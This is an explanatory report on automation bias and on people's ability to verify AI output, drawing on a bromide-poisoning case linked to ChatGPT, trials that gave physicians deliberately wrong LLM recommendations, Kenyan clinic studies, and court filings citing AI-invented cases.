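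Trust in AI is strongly linked to age in some samples. In a Polish social-media survey, *Generative AI use before medical visits* (2026), trust among people who had used AI for health averaged 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. This distrust may reduce overreliance among older people, but it adds to underreliance. Older people may also be no safer with other sources of health information. HealthDay's *Exposure to low-credibility health content limited but increases with age* describes a study of 1,059 US adults in which older people saw more dubious health content online, although exposure was limited overall.

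A trial in Australia tested whether people know what not to ask ChatGPT about their health. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, recruited 619 ChatGPT users without a university education and analyzed the responses of 592. Some watched a short animation about ChatGPT's limits, some saw images with the same message, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

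Average willingness to ask riskier questions, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 in the image group and 2.42 in the animation group. For safer questions, such as what a blood test measures, all three groups averaged about 3.9. Health literacy and age did not predict willingness to ask the riskier questions, but people with limited health literacy were less willing to ask the safer ones. Some of the people the rule is meant to protect may therefore already be missing help they could use.

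The trial fits an argument in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) that people looking for health information usually know too little to verify an LLM's answer. The paper argues that deciding whether to ask an LLM at all is the more useful skill. Ayre and colleagues show that a brief lesson can shift people's intentions in this direction, but it may not change what they type when they are worried about a lump.

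Some evidence does favor health literacy, but it concerns people's intention to check answers. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey by Alhur and Alnasser of 487 adults who had sought health information from AI. Those who rated themselves better at finding and using health information online had stronger intentions to verify the AI's answers. People who found the material mentally taxing were less inclined to verify it and more inclined to follow it unverified. Intentions are weak evidence that people will check, since some people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues did little checking.

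The usual measure of such online skills is also outdated, since it dates from a time when people searched for web pages. *The Relation Between eHealth Literacy and Online Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, a meta-analysis, found almost no connection between scores and how Gen Z looked for health information online. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and called for studies that test performance.

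None of these measures is good enough to decide who gets access to medical answers. A developer using the twelve-question form might exclude four-fifths of German adults or about one-seventh of Finns, depending on the cutoff, and there is no evidence that the people excluded would have missed more errors than the people admitted. Anyone who wanted access could also claim to find everything easy.

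A fairer method would be to test users directly. The developer could show them a mix of right and wrong answers and count how many wrong ones they caught and how many right ones they rejected. But a short test would misclassify many people. For example, on a test with five equally difficult wrong answers and a pass mark of four, someone who catches 58% of errors, as the average participant in the survey did, would pass about 30% of the time, and someone who catches 80% would fail about 26% of the time. A longer test would be more accurate, but fewer people with a sick child would finish it.

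### The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide

The patient in one of the best-known poisonings linked to a chatbot might well have qualified for access under a rule based on education. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric or medical history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. His physical examination was normal, but his blood tests showed abnormalities.

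| Blood test | Result | Normal range or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 126 mmol/L | 98–108 |
| Sodium | 141 mEq/L | normal |
| Bicarbonate | 36 mEq/L | high |
| Anion gap | −21 mEq/L | normally positive |
| Phosphate | below 1 mg/dL | 2.5–4.5 |
| Bromide (sent for separate measurement) | 1,700 mg/L | 0.9–7.3 |

The anion gap is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, which here was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. A result that far below zero suggests one of the inputs is wrong. The hospital measured chloride with an electrode that also responds to bromide, a closely related ion, so a large amount of bromide in the blood showed up as chloride. After talking to poison control specialists and ruling out other explanations, the doctors concluded that bromism, or bromide poisoning, was the most likely cause. The measured bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

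During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid, began to see and hear things that weren't there, and tried to escape. The staff placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic, along with fluids and electrolytes. As he improved, he said he had also had acne, fatigue, insomnia, unusual thirst and slight trouble with coordination. He stayed for three weeks, came off risperidone before he left, and was still well two weeks later.

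He also told them it had started when he read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find only advice about eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, and he decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Bromide was once a common ingredient in over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety, and bromism (bromide poisoning) may have accounted for up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. Bromism became rare after the US Food and Drug Administration removed bromide from use between 1975 and 1989, and a layperson today is unlikely to have heard of it.

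### What the doctors could and could not establish

The doctors never saw the man's conversation, but they inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride could be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Eichenberger and colleagues doubt that a medical expert would have suggested sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

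They also suspect that the man had read about swapping chloride for bromide for some other purpose, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have contained no factual error. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, and a search would have confirmed this. The mistake was applying it to food. Patients checking an answer therefore also need to notice when it is correct but belongs to a different question, and none of the rating experiments above tests for this.

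It is also possible that ChatGPT warned him and he ignored it or forgot. His account is the only evidence of what he read, and he gave it while recovering from psychosis.

### The checks he could have made

The man would probably have learned of the danger if he had looked up sodium bromide itself rather than the idea of replacing chloride. Medical reference works cover the history of bromide poisoning, and he was evidently willing to read. He might also have learned of it by asking the chatbot one more question, such as whether people can safely eat sodium bromide. A pharmacist or a poison control line could have told him within minutes.

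Before he began, he tried to consult the literature and found nobody recommending a diet without chloride. That could have warned him that people need chloride, but he seems to have taken it as a gap he could fill.

He checked the answer by trying it, which was a very poor test. The symptoms came on gradually, and most of them, such as poor sleep and tiredness, have many ordinary causes. The bromide then affected his mind, so he was less able to judge the results. By the time the harm was severe, he believed his neighbor was poisoning him, when the bromide was.

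Someone with no background in nutrition would be less likely to think of eliminating chloride or to feel qualified to try it. The case report links the man's experiment on himself to his studies, though it can't show that he would have been more careful without them. His studies probably taught him enough to form a theory but not enough to see what was wrong with it. He may have been worse off for what he knew, like the participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues who felt familiar with a topic.

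People with this kind of confidence may also prefer advice from machines. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism, which combines distrust of medical institutions with confidence in managing one's own health. More skeptical participants rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. The case report does not describe the man as distrusting doctors. But if the pattern holds more widely, some of the people most drawn to chatbots for medical advice are also among the least likely to check the answer with a doctor.

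OpenAI's terms leave the checking to the user. In August 2025, Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reported that a company spokesperson had responded to the man's case by pointing to terms stating that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions, and that users should not rely on them as a sole source. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* later noted that the company had also told the outlet it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Such a prompt would have helped this man more than the terms did if his question had looked medical, but a question about what can replace chloride might not look medical.

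### What newer models would answer

Nobody appears to have published a retest of the chloride question on newer models. The closest evidence is a *BMJ Open* audit of five popular chatbots. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that half of the chatbots' answers to health questions, including some about nutrition, were somewhat or highly problematic.

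The audit tested free chatbot versions from February 2025, which are newer than the models the man could have used but well behind current ones. According to AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), the researchers also worded their prompts to push the chatbots toward misleading answers, which probably inflates the error rate. But the article adds that people seldom word real health questions carefully. The bromide case supports this, since the man seems to have wrongly assumed that chloride needed replacing when he asked his question.

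A current model would very likely warn someone who said they planned to eat sodium bromide. It is less clear how it would respond to someone who asked only what can replace chloride. The right response is to ask what the replacement is for, but the models that Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 often did not ask such questions before answering.

### What one case can prove

The case report is strong evidence that bromide made the man ill. The level in his blood was extremely high, his symptoms matched old descriptions of bromism, and he stayed well without an antipsychotic once the bromide had cleared. The report is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused him to take bromide. He had already decided to give up chloride, and a web search might have led him to the same substance. Doctors still see bromism in people who got bromide from supplements, sedatives or large amounts of a cough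 medicine, with no chatbot involved.

In other case reports, it is harder even to establish that the chatbot caused the harm. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient whose psychosis began in the context of chatbot use. No blood test can show that a conversation caused a delusion, and they write that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness made worse.

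A single case can show that a kind of harm is possible and suggest how it happens, but measuring how common the harm is requires knowing how many people asked similar questions and what they did next. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If 200 million people asked each week and one in a million came to serious harm, there would be 200 cases a week, and journals would never publish most of them. The true rate could equally be far lower. Journals also don't publish case reports about people who avoided eating something dangerous because they asked a chatbot first.

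## Physicians given wrong AI recommendations

If a doctor had reviewed ChatGPT's answer about chloride, the man with bromide poisoning would very likely have kept using table salt. Physicians can often spot errors and omissions in a medical answer, so the strict version of the rule would let them use almost any medical assistant. US rules on *clinical decision support*, software that gives recommendations on diagnosis, prevention or treatment, also rely on clinicians to review those recommendations independently. Both the strict version and the US rules assume that people who can recognize a wrong answer will do so. Researchers have tested this assumption by deliberately giving doctors wrong recommendations.

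### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task, some with a monitoring aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Students with the aid did worse than those who watched the instruments unaided. They sometimes followed the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it (an *error of commission*), and they also missed events that the aid had failed to announce (an *error of omission*).

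A doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing the wrong antibiotic because the software suggested it, and an error of omission by overlooking a blood clot because the software never mentioned one. Omissions may be the bigger danger with LLMs, since they made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010 and explained automation bias as a problem of how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarizes their review, people are especially prone to skip independent verification when they have a lot to think about. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, mostly of clinical decision support, found that people adopted wrong judgments by relying too much on automated advice.

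*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumor. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation". Time pressure unexpectedly weakened this effect. The finding is a problem for anyone who treats AI as a second opinion, because an AI that repeats a doctor's error makes the error look safer.

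Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

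| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got most of the images wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, and were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

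Some of this research supports the idea behind the rule, that people's ability to check AI output affects how much they rely on it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others, and that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It is still an open question whether a medical license guarantees enough ability to check.

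### The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan

An LLM gives reasons along with its recommendation, so a doctor has more to examine than a single rating. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial that ran from June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would find errors in such recommendations. The trial recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

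Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they chose, a recommendation from GPT-4o. For 22 physicians, all six recommendations were unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

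Three physicians scored each answer's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the answer came from. The researchers also scored the diagnosis each participant ranked first.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
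| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily put more of the strong diagnosticians in one group. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in the characteristics the model includes. Adjustment widened the gap, which suggests that the physicians who received flawed advice had a slight advantage in those characteristics that hid some of the harm.

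Both gaps understate the effect of one wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed-advice group was correct. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with correct advice, the raw gap on the three cases with wrong advice was about 23 points for reasoning and 29 points for the top diagnosis.

These physicians had the knowledge to catch the errors, reference works to consult and recent training in evaluating AI output. Many of them evidently did not check well enough, like the lawyers who have filed invented citations they could have looked up. The trial does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether these physicians would have done better with no advice. That depends on how often a real assistant is wrong, which is surely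 in fewer than half of all cases.

Something similar seems to happen in ordinary hospital work. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot covering 100 hospital admissions in which an AI tool drafted summaries of patients' stays. Resident physicians edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of physician-written summaries, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts.

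### A nudge to make physicians doubt bad advice

Qazi's group then designed a trial of a *nudge*, which changes how software presents a choice without limiting the options. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three sound and three deliberately flawed. All participants see the same recommendations, but the nudge group also sees a colored signal beside each one and is shown how accurate ChatGPT has been on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.

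Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determines the color. The color is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that level but below 100%, and green if it is 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average of 85% would be red and an average of 97% would be orange.

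The registration contains no results, but its design implies that a good result would require physicians to reject flawed recommendations while still accepting sound ones. The signal is green only when all three models are completely confident, so many sound recommendations will probably appear in orange. Physicians who rejected advice because it was orange would avoid some errors but also lose some right answers. Each physician sees three sound recommendations and three flawed ones, so the researchers can count both effects. An average score over all six cases could hide this tradeoff.

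The nudge also relies on other AI systems for part of the checking, so it can help only if those systems detect the errors. An error a researcher inserted into a good answer may be easier to detect than a mistake all three models would have made.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

A study of 16 Penda Health primary care clinics in and around Nairobi shows how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice about real patients. The clinics rely mainly on clinical officers, who are not physicians but are licensed to diagnose and prescribe. From early 2024, clinicians could get advice from GPT-4o by clicking a button in the patient's record, and they were free to ignore it. They had learned in training that the tool makes mistakes.

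For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and rated 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most common problem was an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42 (58% in total). By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that would have helped.

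Bad advice may not be more persuasive than good advice, because the way the panel identified harm probably explains part of the difference in how often clinicians adopted each. The researchers audited the 37 major concerns and found that many were judgment calls. Most involved an omission, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" that kind of advice by carrying on as planned, whereas acting on helpful advice meant changing the plan. This is closer to the pathologists' false confirmation than to a clinician giving up a right answer for a wrong one.

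Follow-up reviews found that none of the harmful recommendations had led to an adverse outcome for a patient. But with no injuries among 67 adopted recommendations, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 4%.

Clinicians' reluctance to use good advice was the more common failure. The panel had safety concerns about 547 of the clinicians' initial notes (37%), far more than about the AI's recommendations. In 362 consultations, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool. In 118, they removed or reduced a risk after using the tool. Agweyu and colleagues link this reluctance partly to clinicians losing confidence in the tool after it gave advice that did not suit the clinics, such as suggesting tests the clinics did not offer.

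*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), also by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial in the same clinics that measured patient outcomes. The trial used a newer version of the tool that ran automatically during the visit. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of this type of tool at Penda, describes green, yellow and red ratings that show how serious a possible error is.

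Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes the possibility of no effect. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably in part because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

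The whole trial had six deaths and 27 hospitalizations, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Reviewers also found that clinicians with AI more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and its results suggest any benefit to patients is modest.

It also gives the clearest figures on how well these clinicians judged the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4%. Since so little of the advice was bad, most of the unjustified choices must have involved advice the panel considered safe.

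### Physicians who scored below the model they were using

In Kenya, clinicians missed many chances to improve their decisions. A doctor's review can also make a model's answers worse if the model is right more often than the doctor. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial that drew attention to this problem, tested in 2023 whether GPT-4 helped physicians make diagnoses.

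Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 alongside conventional resources, and the rest had only conventional resources.

The physicians' median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results "sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration".

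Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians lacked practice in prompting. Everett, Bunning and colleagues followed up on this idea in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026) by building a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticized both. They gave it to 70 US physicians, using the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other wrote down its own answers first, which served as the baseline for physicians without AI.

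| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians did better with both ways of working than with conventional resources, and the difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it could be due to chance. The new design could plausibly explain the improvement over the 2024 trial, but these physicians also had more experience with AI. 8% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

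The AI's advice still made some answers worse. Among the physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. Answering first makes physicians less likely to copy the AI, but it also makes the AI more likely to copy them. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first and 3% of the time when the AI had.

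Other trials have mostly found that AI helps physicians but does not make them better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Goh's group on decisions about patient care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. The paper also cites 2026 reviews in which clinicians with LLMs made better diagnoses on average than clinicians without them. The benefit varied widely, and the reviews found a substantial risk of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

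### When an expert's review helps and when it hurts

Whether a physician's review improves an AI's answers depends on how many wrong answers the physician corrects and how many right ones the physician spoils:

> Gain from review = share of answers that are wrong × chance the reviewer corrects a wrong one − share that are right × chance the reviewer spoils a right one

A dermatology study provides real numbers for this calculation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first unaided and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an LLM assistant that cites medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the 736 final answers were right, grouped by whether the physician's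 unaided answer and CORA's answer were right.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 467 of 473 | 31 of 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 110 of 171 | 0 of 44 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers (33.7%) but replaced 67 of its 644 right answers (10.4%) with wrong ones. Their review therefore lowered accuracy by about 4.9 percentage points compared with accepting every answer (12.5% × 33.7% − 87.5% × 10.4%), although they still did much better with CORA than without it.

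The physicians' knowledge limited which of CORA's errors they could correct. Nearly half of the errors were on questions the physicians had also answered wrongly, and they corrected none of these. CORA's and the physicians' mistakes overlapped more than expected by chance, presumably because some questions were hard for both.

With the same two rates, review would leave accuracy unchanged if the assistant were right about 76% of the time. It would raise accuracy by about seven percentage points if the assistant were right 60% of the time, and lower it by nearly ten if the assistant were right 98% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because both rates would change with the assistant's accuracy.

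The calculation also counts every mistake equally. If the errors that physicians catch are more than about twice as harmful as the ones they introduce, the review in this study would have been worthwhile even though it lowered accuracy. A developer or hospital could try to get the benefit without losing accuracy by limiting what reviewers do, for example by asking them to stop dangerous prescriptions but not to revise every diagnosis.

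In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Emanuel and colleagues went further, arguing that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They cited a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in and outside medicine. Adding AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results less accurate than the AI's alone. Emanuel and colleagues partly blamed people's tendency to distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

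Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The arithmetic holds regardless, but the essay concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases.

That concession matters because in most of these comparisons, the AI that worked "alone" was given findings written up by someone who had already questioned and examined the patient. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, make this point about a study in which an OpenAI model outscored attending physicians on real emergency cases. Even the limited information available when patients first arrived came from clinicians' notes. The model was also not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

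A doctor who uses an assistant both supplies it with the facts and judges its answer, and the case against human review applies only to the judging. In the Oxford trial, the models named a relevant condition much less often when they had to rely on what members of the public told them. A hospital that removed the physician to avoid a loss like the five points in the CORA study could lose far more by leaving patients to decide which symptoms to mention.

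## Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and a citation normally tells the reader where to find the decision. Chatbots sometimes cite decisions that don't exist. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer who doubts that a case exists can look it up, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis has to weigh it against what she knows about the patient. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that lets anyone paste in a citation and see whether the case exists. The check takes minutes and needs no legal training, but both lawyers and laypeople have kept filing invented cases.

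The people who didn't check answers in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues had little to lose. A lawyer who files a fake case can lose thousands of dollars and is sometimes suspended from practice, so low stakes can't fully explain why people don't check.

Several people can each fail to check whether a cited case exists, even though the check is easy. In a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, a trial judge issued an order that relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and she had cited two of the fake cases in an earlier filing. She then cited more fake cases to the appeals court, which noticed and imposed a $2,500 penalty.

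Asking a second chatbot to check a citation may not help, because two tools can invent the same case name. In *Parra v. United States*, a man without a lawyer cited a decision called *Tucker v. United States*. The judge looked up the cited page and found the middle of an unrelated tax case. In an earlier lawsuit, another person's AI tool had also invented a *Tucker v. United States*. The judge guessed that both tools had drawn the name from the Tucker Act, a law that governs the judge's court.

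### How many cases courts have found

Both of these cases come from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material and discussed it in more than a passing reference. The database had 206 cases in July 2025, according to NPR (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

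The database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the US, when Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October 2026. Of the US cases, 885 (59%) involved a *self-represented litigant*, someone who goes to court without a lawyer, and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

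The split seems to support the idea that users' ability to check answers matters. Self-represented people appear in about a sixth of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, but in three-fifths of the US cases in the database. The comparison is rough because the database also covers state courts, where going without a lawyer is more common. Self-represented people may also use chatbots more than lawyers do. And the lawyers' share is still large for a group that knows how to look up cases and has a professional duty to do so.

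The number of new cases has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise somewhat, since decisions take time to find and courts often rule months after a filing.

Other countries have far fewer known cases. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October 2026. For Canada, Charlotin lists at least five decisions from the two weeks to July 9, 2025, all involving self-represented people. In one, an Alberta court ignored the bad citations and did not order the litigant to pay costs. In another, a tribunal ordered a litigant identified as BW to pay 1,000 Canadian dollars for time wasted on irrelevant evidence. BW had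 also cited a made-up version of a statute. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is especially strong because US court records are easier to get, so the differences between countries are weak evidence of who checks more carefully.

### The lawyers who got caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases from the database, up to October 2025. In each case, the court or an opponent had found errors in a lawyer's filing and suspected or confirmed that AI had caused them. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, of which half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

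Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, too little support and misplaced trust in colleagues. Many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools make things up. A lawyer working alone also has no colleague to read a draft. But most US law firms are small, and Pfefferkorn does not compare her sample with the firms behind ordinary filings, so the figures don't show that lawyers in small firms check less often than others.

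Lawyers who knew about the risk sometimes still filed invented material. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. He still filed a brief with invented quotations, and the court fined him $2,500. In Pfefferkorn's sample, five lawyers appeared in more than one case, although some may have filed the later papers before a judge caught the first.

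Lawyers who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its answers. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US lawyer cases named the tool used. About half of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, but 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, a 2025 article measured error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search a database before answering. Those products have changed since, but a federal appeals court still warned lawyers about them in April 2026, after a lawyer admitted using a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. A trusted brand may encourage automation bias, as reliable software can in a hospital.

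### Why the counts cannot give an error rate

An invented case enters the database only if someone files it, the judge or the other side notices, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The database therefore leaves out fakes that lawyers catch before filing and fakes that nobody catches, so it cannot be used to measure how often chatbots invent cases or how often people check for them.

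The number of filings written with AI is also unknown, but it is clearly much larger than the number of cases in the database. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI-text detector on random samples of federal civil complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged none or almost none from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Their figures imply about 247,000 federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, again excluding prisoners' cases. At that rate, more than 40,000 complaints a year would contain AI-written text, not counting motions, briefs or state court filings. Charlotin logged fewer than 1,400 cases worldwide in nearly eleven months of 2026. Chatbots may seldom invent cases, most people may check the citations, or courts may miss most of the inventions, and these counts can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

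An audit of a random sample of filings could settle this. Yin (2026) did something similar for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimating that 146,932 references invented by AI appeared in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Courts may do better, because the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check citations. Shah and Levy say they plan to measure invented citations in complaints but have not yet reported a result.

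### Mistakes that are harder to find

A real case can still be the wrong one to cite. Hicks lists four kinds of mistake and the check that catches each. The last column of the table adds a judgment about whether a layperson could do that check.

| Mistake | What catches it | Could a layperson do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation lookup | Yes |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case | Sometimes, with time and effort |
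| A later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, which tracks what later courts have said about a decision | Usually only with a paid subscription |
| The argument gives away a point or omits a strong one | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Rarely |

The problems in the lower rows also occur with newer, stronger models. Hicks cites recent research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A self-represented litigant who looked up every case in such a brief would find that they all existed, and might trust the brief more as a result.

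Lawyers also sometimes fix a fake quotation or citation but leave the accompanying legal claims, which are harder to correct. When the lawyer in Brinsa's account learned that his quotations were fake, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which Vaquill describes, the fake cases had been removed from a filing, but the statements of law they were supposed to support remained. The court, in Oregon, called this a coverup. Penalties and legal fees in that case reached $110,204, compared with a median of $3,000 for US lawyer cases with a dollar figure.

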